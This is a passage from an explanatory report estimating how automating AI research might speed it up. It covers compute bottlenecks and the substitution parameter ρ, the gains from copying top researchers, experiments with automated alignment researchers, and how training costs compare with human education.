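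For example, suppose ρ = −0.4 and labour increases 100-fold. Then 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, the average of 1 and 0.158 is 0.579, and 0.579^(−2.5) is 3.9, so research input rises 3.9-fold. Even unlimited labour would raise it only 5.7-fold.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
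| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The value of ρ matters little for a tenfold gain unless it is strongly negative, but it matters a great deal for a thousandfold gain. Progress may also rise by less than research input does. If a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5 applies to the combined input, unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4 makes progress only 2.4 times as fast.

The laboratory can gain somewhat more by moving chips from AI labour to experiments. Suppose it divides its chips equally between the two, and AI labour then becomes 100 times more efficient. With ρ = −0.4, the laboratory does best by using 21% of the chips for labour and 79% for experiments. Research input then rises 4.9-fold, compared with 3.9-fold if the split stays equal. As labour comes to need almost no compute, nearly all the chips can go to experiments. This nearly doubles experiment compute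 and raises the maximum gain from 5.7-fold to 11.3-fold.

Epoch AI's researchers took the value of −0.4 from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, and used it to illustrate how a shortage of compute could stop an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He says estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

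One of his reasons is that such studies usually compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. AI could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Most of the studies also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has no use for many of them, but over the years it can adopt methods that need more workers and fewer machines. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this may explain why ρ is close to zero in the long run. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

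He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If better software halves the compute needed to train a given model, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so the ceiling in the formula rises as software improves. If software cuts the compute needed per AI researcher and per experiment at the same rate, both inputs grow together, and a shortage of chips does not by itself stop an acceleration. This argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training runs, since those keep growing.

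Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings implied by most economic estimates implausibly low. With unlimited labour, a laboratory could improve every piece of its software, choose far better experiments and look for methods that need little compute. He thinks this would speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than 30-fold, which would require ρ to be above −0.3 and −0.2 respectively. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he assumes much of what he is trying to show. Someone who thinks experiments are the main constraint could accept a ceiling of six.

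Davidson himself thinks that is quite possible. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using data from AI laboratories instead of factories. They looked at how laboratories responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. Compute per researcher should rise a lot if the two are good substitutes, and hardly change if they work only in fixed proportions.

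They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ = 1 (ρ = 0), halving the relative price of compute doubles the compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and compute per researcher more than doubles.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, 27 laboratory-years in all. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI, and used chip rental prices as the price of compute. They had almost no data on research compute. One press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, so they assumed the same ratio for every laboratory in every year.

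In the version based on raw compute, σ was 2.58. At that value, a laboratory uses six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves. The corresponding ρ is 0.61, so in the production function with equal weights, 100 times the labour would give about 35 times the research input, and adding more labour would keep raising research input without limit.

They also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments at close to frontier scale, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

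The answers are opposite because they depend on how the price of compute is measured. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if compute could replace labour. But training runs grew so much that each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, laboratories spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour.

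Each version has a serious weakness. If the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. The frontier version depends heavily on the assumed ratio of one third. Fixing that ratio means every laboratory can run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so research compute cancels out of the calculation. The estimate then only shows whether staff numbers moved with relative prices after accounting for the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

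Both versions also assume that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. But a fast-growing company may be unable to recruit and train people quickly enough, or may get its compute through a special deal with an investor. It might then buy more chips simply because it cannot take on more staff.

The study therefore does little to narrow the range of plausible values for ρ, but it does show that the dispute depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Cheap AI labour could be extremely valuable if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and worth very little if they need experiments close to the size of the latest models.

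### Has compute ever been a hard limit?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that a strongly negative ρ conflicts with the history of AI. Compute for experiments grew about 100 million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew only 1,000- or 10,000-fold. The formula treats the two inputs symmetrically, so if a shortage of compute can make extra labour useless, a shortage of labour can also make extra compute useless.

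The production function makes his objection easy to check. Suppose labour and compute were in balance in 2012 and ρ was −0.4. After compute had grown 100 million times and labour about 3,000 times, another doubling of compute would raise research input by only about 1%. Laboratories would then have had little reason to buy more, yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in 2026. Much of that spending goes on serving customers, but researchers also still want more compute for experiments.

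The starting point is also arbitrary. Greenblatt imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Someone there who applied the formula with ρ = −0.4 and set the current position to 1 would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real laboratories already progress much faster than that.

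Davidson replies that the formula applies from a point where both inputs are valuable. Today's laboratories pay high salaries and also want more chips, so neither input seems useless at the margin. In Bob's world, compute would be nearly worthless because he could not use what he had, so there would be no reason to set the two weights equal.

He does accept the historical objection to the simple formula, and says it strengthens his view that ρ must be above −0.2 if the input is raw compute. He thinks the objection is weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If each experiment uses 1% as much compute as a frontier training run, a laboratory can run 100 of them with the compute for one frontier run. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about as fast as laboratories' total compute, or faster, so the number of experiments they can run has probably fallen slightly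 over the past decade. Effective labour, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, may have grown only tenfold. A tenfold rise in labour per experiment would make experiments scarcer, but extra labour would still have some value.

This weakens Davidson's own argument that progress should have slowed if near-frontier experiments were a real bottleneck, because their number had fallen. If ρ is −0.4, the number of these experiments halves and effective labour grows tenfold, research input still rises by about 46%. Continued progress therefore does not rule out ρ = −0.4 for frontier-scale experiments.

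Greenblatt's other objection starts from an imagined company with OpenAI's chips, whose staff think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If researchers' speed and ability matter that much below OpenAI's current level, it would be odd if an equal improvement above that level made almost no difference.

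Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling. A defender of the ceiling could reply that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas actual researchers complain of having too little. That complaint is some evidence that labour is no longer OpenAI's main constraint. But Davidson doubts that even the slow company would run out of uses for compute, since it could search automatically through many designs or run every experiment at full scale.

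The exchange makes a strongly negative ρ hard to defend for raw compute. It leaves the question open for frontier-scale experiments, where the ratio of the two inputs has changed much less, so history is less informative.

### Cheaper labour and more capable labour

So far, this report has treated each AI researcher as equivalent to some number of human researchers. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, doubts, like Chan and colleagues, that enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

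Tasks that still need people limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. Capability gains alone spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. In the model, better quality on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

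Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of these tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes just under half of the improvement to software. His resulting estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

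When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose.

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so the disputed fall in the price of AI labour matters a great deal. Estimates of efficiency growth from Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year in logarithms, or annual improvements of 9% to about threefold. The highest comes from Gundlach and colleagues' prices for openly available models. Dividing Zhu's price decline of 0.51 in logarithms by the growth of staff would put the return at only 0.6, below the threshold, while Epoch AI's 13-fold fall would put it at 3, above the threshold. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and changing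 profits, so neither figure measures software efficiency cleanly.

His model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls a major limitation. It describes how quickly research labour could grow, but that labour would still need experiments. With ρ = −0.4 and a fixed number of experiments, research input could rise at most 5.7 times, however much labour grew.

### Measuring ρ inside a laboratory

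Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for research at the frontier. More years of spending data would help only a little, because laboratories choose staff and compute together and both have grown almost continuously.

A laboratory could learn more by varying labour and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams random compute budgets, which would show how much compute matters. To estimate ρ, the laboratory would also need to vary labour within each budget. AI agents make this much easier, because a laboratory can give a project ten times as many agents overnight and take them away a month later.

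If ρ is zero, ten times the labour multiplies research input by the same amount whatever the compute budget. If ρ is negative, extra labour helps less when compute is scarce and more when it is plentiful:

| ρ | Gain from 10 times the labour, with a tenth of usual compute | With usual compute | With 10 times usual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

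The laboratory could measure each project's success by how much it reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score. Difficulties with parallel work would shrink all the measured gains, but would not by themselves make the gains depend on the compute budget. Gains that rise with the budget would therefore be evidence that ρ is negative.

The projects would have to last long enough for teams to change their methods, or the experiment would repeat the short-run bias that Davidson sees in factory data. The amount of labour would also need to vary widely between projects. A tenfold change could distinguish −0.4 from 0 fairly easily, but at the usual compute budget −0.1 and 0 differ by only about 6%, so separating them might take a hundredfold or thousandfold change. The result would apply only to the agents tested, and better ones might make better use of scarce compute.

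To test which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right, the laboratory would also have to vary the size of experiments. It could give every team the same total compute but limit some to runs a thousandth the size of the latest training run, and others to a hundredth or a tenth. It would then try each team's best method in a large run. If the teams with small experiments did just as well, the number of near-frontier experiments would not be the constraint, and cheap labour would be worth much more than the frontier version implies.

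## What is gained if every researcher is as able as the best?

Cheap labour lets a laboratory employ more researchers of a given ability. Copying the best researcher would raise average ability, by an amount that depends on how much ability varies among researchers.

If ten researchers have two good ideas each per year, ten copies of any one of them would have the same total, 20. If nine have one idea each and the tenth has eleven, the total is still 20, but ten copies of the tenth would have 110.

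### From inequality to a gain

Researchers' output roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most researchers produce less than the average, and a few produce far more. The standard deviation of the logarithm, s, determines how unequal their output is.

Average output is e^(s²/2) times the output of the median researcher, who stands in the middle of the ranking. The researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, produces e^(3.09s) times as much as the median. Bringing everyone from the average up to that level therefore multiplies total output by:

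gain = e^(3.09s − s²/2)

| s | Best in a thousand, relative to the median | Average, relative to the median | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 1.13 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 22 | 1.65 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 103 | 3.1 | 33 |

These are gains in research labour. With λ = 0.5, a 13-fold gain makes progress 3.6 times as fast. That conversion may be too pessimistic for gains in ability, because one researcher who does the work of 13 avoids the duplication that can occur among 13 separate researchers.

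### How unequal are scientists?

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted publications and found that some people produce new science at least fifty times as fast as others. The implied gain depends on which researchers are being compared. If the best of a thousand researchers is fifty times as fast as the worst, s is about 0.63 and the gain is about 6. If the best is fifty times as fast as the median, s is about 1.3 and the gain is about 22.

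Zener (1968) describes a typical research staff in which more than a third of the people published nothing in four years and a very small group wrote much of what was published. He built on Shockley's explanation that productivity is the product of several nearly independent factors. Suppose research takes five skills, such as choosing a problem and knowing when to give up on it. Someone 50% better at each produces 1.5^5, or 7.6, times as much. Multiplying many independent factors gives a log-normal distribution, and *Distribution of Asympotic Number of Citations for Researchers and Departments Are Lognormal* (2015) finds that pattern in researchers' long-run citations too.

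Paper and citation counts can exaggerate differences in ability. *Lotka and the distribution of scientific productivity* describes how scientists who do slightly better early on receive more scholarships, grants and invitations and so pull further ahead, while others who started almost level fall behind or drop out. An AI company can copy a scientist's skill, but it can't give every copy a larger share of resources than the rest. Paper counts can also hide differences in ability, since a breakthrough and a minor result each add one paper.

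Pay is not a much better measure of ability. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite a study in which cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose among the top 3% of earners. Pay can overstate ability, because companies bidding for a researcher may pay a great deal for a small advantage over the next candidate or for her knowledge of a rival's methods. It can also understate ability. A researcher who makes a $1 billion training run 10% cheaper saves her employer $100 million, and few employees are paid anything like that.

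### What laboratory staff expect

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster AI research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median one.

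The median answer was 6.25 times, somewhat above the four times that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. The median for research taste alone, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, was 3.25 times. If the effects of research taste and engineering skill multiply, differences in engineering, much of it programming, account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

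The respondents were estimating progress on a fixed compute budget, so the figure already accounts for scarce chips. It is also a speed-up in progress, which takes a larger proportional increase in labour to match. With λ = 0.5, a company of median researchers would need 39 times as many researchers to progress 6.25 times as fast.

A real company already employs its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing today's staff would capture half the effect in multiplicative terms. That gives a 2.5-fold speed-up, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 5. With the illustrative growth figures used earlier (λ = 0.5 and a workforce growing at 30% a year), this speed-up would shorten ten years of progress to 5.8 years.

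The survey is thin evidence. Eight people who knew the forecasters guessed at a company that nobody has ever worked in.

### What ten times more effective compute adds

AI systems could become more able than today's best researchers. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much they would improve with each tenfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Assuming that AI has already taken over AI research, he estimates that each tenfold rise would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in ability that he expresses in two ways.

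One measure is rank, where each step improves an AI's place among human professionals 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. For an AI that already ranks first, a step is as large as the gap between the best engineer on one Earth and the best across 20 Earths.

The other is about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above ranks first. Greenblatt thinks rank may be a better measure near the top of the human range but understates progress beyond it. He expects the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

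He bases the figure of 1.2 on several sources. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams, ranging from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. OpenAI's successive reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each gained about one standard deviation on competitive programming and mathematics. He gets higher estimates from the relation between human brain size and IQ (2 to 6) and from the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4). He gives most weight to the language models and calls the whole exercise speculative.

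Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year after full automation. That growth would raise the ability of automated researchers by 7.2 standard deviations, from just below the best humans to about six standard deviations above them.

A standard deviation describes where a researcher ranks, but a forecaster needs to know how it changes the pace of research. Tom Davidson has two conflicting estimates of how fast research becomes when effective training compute rises tenfold. The parameters of his own model imply 4 times as fast, while combining the AI 2027 survey with Greenblatt's estimate gave him 2.2 times.

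The lower figure is easy to reproduce roughly. Greenblatt puts a company's median employee about three standard deviations below its best few. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold step, AI needs 2.5 steps to cross that gap. If crossing it makes research 6.25 times as fast, each step multiplies the speed by 6.25^(1/2.5), or about 2.1. Davidson's first attempt gave 1.5 because he used the 2.5-fold speed-up from replacing a company's actual staff. A workforce of AI copies is uniform before and after an upgrade, so the relevant comparison is between an all-median company and an all-best one.

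Part of the remaining gap exists because Greenblatt assumes that some of each tenfold rise goes to copies and speed, while Davidson assumes for his figure of 4 that it all goes to ability. But Greenblatt thinks concentrating on ability would add only 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2, since many advances make a system cheaper or faster without making it cleverer. That would raise 2.1 to about 2.4 at most. Davidson concedes he may have given ability too much weight.

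The lower number also implies that doubling effective training compute speeds up research less than doubling the number of copies of the old model, which Davidson finds implausible. If research becomes 2.2 times as fast with each tenfold rise in effective training compute, a doubling makes it 1.27 times as fast, whereas doubling the number of copies makes it 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5. AI companies do keep paying for better training, although they also do it to attract customers.

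He acknowledges a deeper problem with his model. It estimates how many extra ordinary researchers would match a slight improvement in ability, then repeats that step up to levels of ability that no number of ordinary researchers could match. It also puts no limit on how much extra researchers can help. He hopes that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

### If the best people already decide

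In a company where the best scientists choose the projects, their judgement already guides everyone else's work. The survey figures depend heavily on this. If output added up across a log-normal workforce, and the best person were the best in a thousand, a 6.25-fold gap would put s at 0.59. The average would be only 1.2 times the median, and replacing the actual staff with people as able as the best would speed up research about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who estimate 2.5, therefore assume that the best people already contribute far more than their share of the staff suggests.

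A company can divide its compute just as unequally. Suppose the best researchers learn 3.25 times as much from each experiment as their median colleagues, as the survey suggests. If they direct a twentieth of the compute, putting them in charge of all of it makes research 2.9 times as fast. If they already direct half, it makes research 1.5 times as fast. Better tools may let the best researchers use an even larger share before AI takes over the research completely, so part of the gain would come before then.

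However, a chief scientist can choose a project but can't supervise everyone working on it. Other people decide how to set up the control experiment, whether an odd result is a bug, and when to stop an unpromising run. Copies of the chief scientist could make all of those decisions. How much this adds depends on how much of research taste lies in small decisions like these rather than in large ones like the choice of project, which the survey did not cover.

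### If returns to intelligence level off

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, argue that additional intelligence adds less and less output when other inputs stay fixed. A better controller makes a car factory waste less, but the machines still limit how many cars it can build. They use the production function described earlier, with physical production and intelligence as the two inputs, and also take its substitution parameter from Oberfield and Raval. In an AI laboratory, experiment compute is the counterpart of the machines.

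Their evidence is weaker for research than for the economy. They note that two future Nobel prizewinners were tested and rejected for Lewis Terman's long study of children with high IQs. This shows that an IQ test can miss scientific ability, but it is little evidence of what that ability is worth. They also cite falling research productivity, but that concerns adding more researchers rather than better ones. They acknowledge that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, and suggest that intelligence may have better returns when people use it to improve intelligence.

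Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research taste increases what a laboratory learns from each experiment. A researcher who picks experiments that are twice as valuable doubles progress without running more of them. Adding researchers could not do that once all the chips were in use. There must be a limit, since an experiment can yield only so much information, but they see no sign that the best people are close to it. They guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researchers have three times the taste of its median researcher.

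A later survey of 12 people for the AI Futures model, the successor to their forecast, supports the same conclusion. The gain from each standard deviation of ability was about as large between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The model therefore multiplies research taste by the same factor for each standard deviation, up to a limit. Every three standard deviations multiply it by about 3.7, so someone nine above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, though no such person is known. Modelling choices of this kind matter a lot to forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of a three- to five-year shift in its median date for fully automated coding to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research.

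Greenblatt accepts that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range even though they hold up within it. This would limit what superhuman researchers add, but it would not reduce the gain from raising everyone to the level of the best people alive. Colleagues can see what those people get done on today's hardware.

### If the copies think alike

Ten copies of the best scientist share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this multiplies the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95, though they call the estimate a wild guess. At 0.28, their 2.5-fold gain from ability becomes a loss, since 2.5 × 0.28 is 0.7. At the geometric mean of the range, about 0.52, only a 1.3-fold gain remains.

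An experiment in April 2026 gives some idea of the effect. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7.

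Similar thinking therefore hurt the results, but a few vague sentences prevented much of the harm. Anthropic also suggests that volume might make up for a lack of taste, because cheap researchers can try ideas that a more discerning person would skip.

A larger study in August found less harm from similarity. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in small AI models. Five copies worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the same literature survey, proposed training methods, tested them and posted the results on a shared forum.

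The copies converged strongly on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. At that rate, a team that tries 150 methods makes only three attempts at anything else. Yet scores kept rising during the runs while the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly, and variety did not correlate with success across the ten problems.

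Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether more variety would help, which that correlation cannot show. Starting the five copies from five different human ideas did not help. Accepting only methods that a judge considered novel gave scores at least as good as before, but in a separate audit the resulting model behaved much better on one problem and worse on another. In a single trial without the forum, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, so the copies may have gained more from learning from one another than from thinking differently.

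The August problems came with a large literature and a clear score, which the copies could use to decide when to change methods. On some problems they did switch once another method performed better. Blind spots should be more dangerous where nobody has listed the possible approaches or nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

A laboratory that hires ever more people must eventually accept less able ones, whereas the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. A laboratory using AI researchers could also mix models with different training, if it can find several of similar ability.

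### Automated researchers against 28 people

Chen and colleagues also compared the copies with 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written about at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues implemented each one and ran it three times.

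The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the copies closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A copy cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a person cost $150.

The people, however, had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the copies could test a method, read the score and try again. The copies' result was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements on each problem, which makes it look better than it is. The best human idea came from about four per problem. If the copies worked at a steady pace over the full 48 hours, they would have tried around 20 methods before overtaking the best human idea, so their advantage seems to lie more in the number of ideas they tried than in the quality of each.

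Human judgement added little in the study. The 30 runs given a human idea to start from did about as well as the 30 in which the copies chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of published research, so even the unguided copies drew on a great deal of human thought.

The contest also covered a narrow kind of research. Each method had to train a small model in about half an hour on a single chip, and automatic tests measured the result. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In April, by contrast, Anthropic tried the copies' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading laboratories may have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

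### Measuring ability at fixed compute

Neither the staff survey nor the contest measures how much faster research goes when abler researchers replace weaker ones and nothing else changes. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning projects to teams that differ in ability but have the same experiment compute and deadline.

| Team | What a comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of a weaker system | The starting point |
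| Ten copies of a stronger system | The value of ability |
| One stronger copy directing nine weaker ones | How much of that value good direction supplies |
| Ten equally strong systems with different training | The cost of thinking alike |
| A hundred copies of the weaker system | Whether numbers can replace ability |

The laboratory could score the teams by the compute their methods save, as in the trial of labour and compute described earlier. All teams should be able to test and revise their ideas, which the 28 people in the August study could not do.

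Luck would make the results noisy. If luck alone gives the results of otherwise equal teams a log-standard deviation of 1, the laboratory needs about 33 projects from each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference. With AI teams, running that many projects depends mainly on having enough compute.

Some of the teams would have to be human, because a trial with only AI teams could compare two AI systems but not show where either ranks among human researchers. Colleagues should rank the human researchers before the trial begins, because a ranking based on the trial's own results would reflect luck as well as ability.

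## What is saved when a researcher's training is paid for once and copied?

Copying a trained AI system saves surprisingly little money per researcher compared with educating people one at a time. But it could save a lot of time, because research in a new field would not be delayed while people learned it.

### Twenty-three years of education

Computer scientists who finished an American doctorate in 2024 had typically started graduate school seven years earlier, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from the US government's science statistics centre (NCSES). With 12 years of school and four of college, that makes about 23 years of education. Across all fields, NCSES puts the median age at doctorate at 31.4, partly because many people take jobs between degrees.

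The United States spends an average of $20,387 a year per student from primary school to university, according to the OECD (2025). At that rate, 23 years of education cost about $470,000, or $13,400 for each year of a 35-year career. That is less than 2% of the $750,000 a year assumed earlier for a researcher's pay. A doctorate probably costs more per year than the average, but even three times the total would be only about 5% of pay.

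Each student also takes up little of teachers' time. American pupils have roughly 1,000 hours of lessons a year, and primary classes have about 20 pupils. If classes stayed that size, 12 years of school would take about 600 hours of teaching per pupil. A computer science doctorate typically lasts 5.6 years, so an hour a week with a supervisor would add about 280 hours. Those hours are more valuable because the supervisor could have spent them on research.

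The largest saving is the student's own time. Someone who begins research at 27 and works for 35 years retires at 62. If that person could do research from birth, they would have 62 research years instead of 35, or 1.8 times as many. With λ = 0.5, this would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The true gain in research years must be smaller, since infants can't do research.

### The burden of knowledge

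The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower subject and depending on colleagues who know the rest.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Specialisation rose by about 6% per decade, judging by how seldom solo inventors switched fields between patents. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. The team-size and specialisation trends cover a broad set of patents, but the ages come from a public birthday website that matched only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these were not a random sample.

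Inventors of furniture and of nuclear equipment both tended to get their first patent at about 29, although one might expect nuclear physics to take longer to learn. Jones explains this by supposing that people weigh the income from a career against the preparation it requires. Too few would enter a field that required much more study for the same income, so people in difficult fields learn a smaller part of the subject and work in larger teams. In his example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the microprocessor's architecture but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip, because they did not know how.

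The delay is larger among the most successful. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) estimates that American Nobel prizewinners and great inventors typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. They did not compensate by becoming more productive later in life. For someone who stops at 62, the later start shortens a career from 39 years to 31, so reversing the whole delay would add only about a quarter to the number of research years. The gain in discoveries could be larger if people are most inventive when young.

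More recent figures, however, show that education up to the doctorate has not kept getting longer. According to NCSES, the median time from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in science and engineering peaked at 9.3 years in 1994 and had fallen to 8.0 by 2024. These figures leave out the temporary research jobs that many scientists take afterwards, and the burden may also have shifted further towards specialisation.

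If Jones is right, copying could do more than provide a one-off gain. In his model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as a shortage of easy ideas does. Part of the historical β may therefore reflect how slowly people learn. An AI system that knew Hoff's, Mazor's and Faggin's subjects equally well would avoid some of that slowdown. But AI has a growing burden too, because each generation of models has needed far more computation to train than the last.

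### A field that does not have to wait

Suppose a new field has 100 experts, who each supervise two doctoral students at a time. If every student takes 5.6 years and stays in the field, and nobody retires, the number of experts triples every 5.6 years and grows a hundredfold in about 23 years. An AI company that had one system with the same expertise could run a hundred times as many copies as soon as it had the chips.

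That jump in labour could bring advances forward by up to 23 years, which could matter far more than the 1.8-fold gain in research years.

Real fields can grow faster than in this example, because people move in from neighbouring ones. OpenAI, for instance, grew rapidly after late 2022 mostly by hiring people whom others had already trained. Copying adds most when few people anywhere have the necessary expertise. But a human or AI still has to develop that expertise first, with few papers or examples to learn from.

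### Training cost per copy

AI models learn much less efficiently than people. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that they need about a million times as much data. It also gives the optimists' reply, that a company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company that has used 10^28 operations, or basic calculations, to train an AI researcher. It runs 200,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Divided among the copies, the training comes to 5 × 10^22 operations each. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, or 10^23 to 10^24 over about thirty years, which is their figure for a human lifetime. Each copy's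 share is therefore smaller than a person's lifetime total, though it would be larger if there were fewer than 10,000 copies.

All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody has yet trained the AI researcher they describe. Chan and colleagues do, however, estimate the number of copies at 20 million, based on OpenAI's existing hardware. Dividing 10^28 operations among 20 million copies gives 5 × 10^20 each, with a range from 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^21.

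However, a person can use an education for decades, whereas a company may replace a model within months. Suppose the imagined company replaces its AI researcher after six months:

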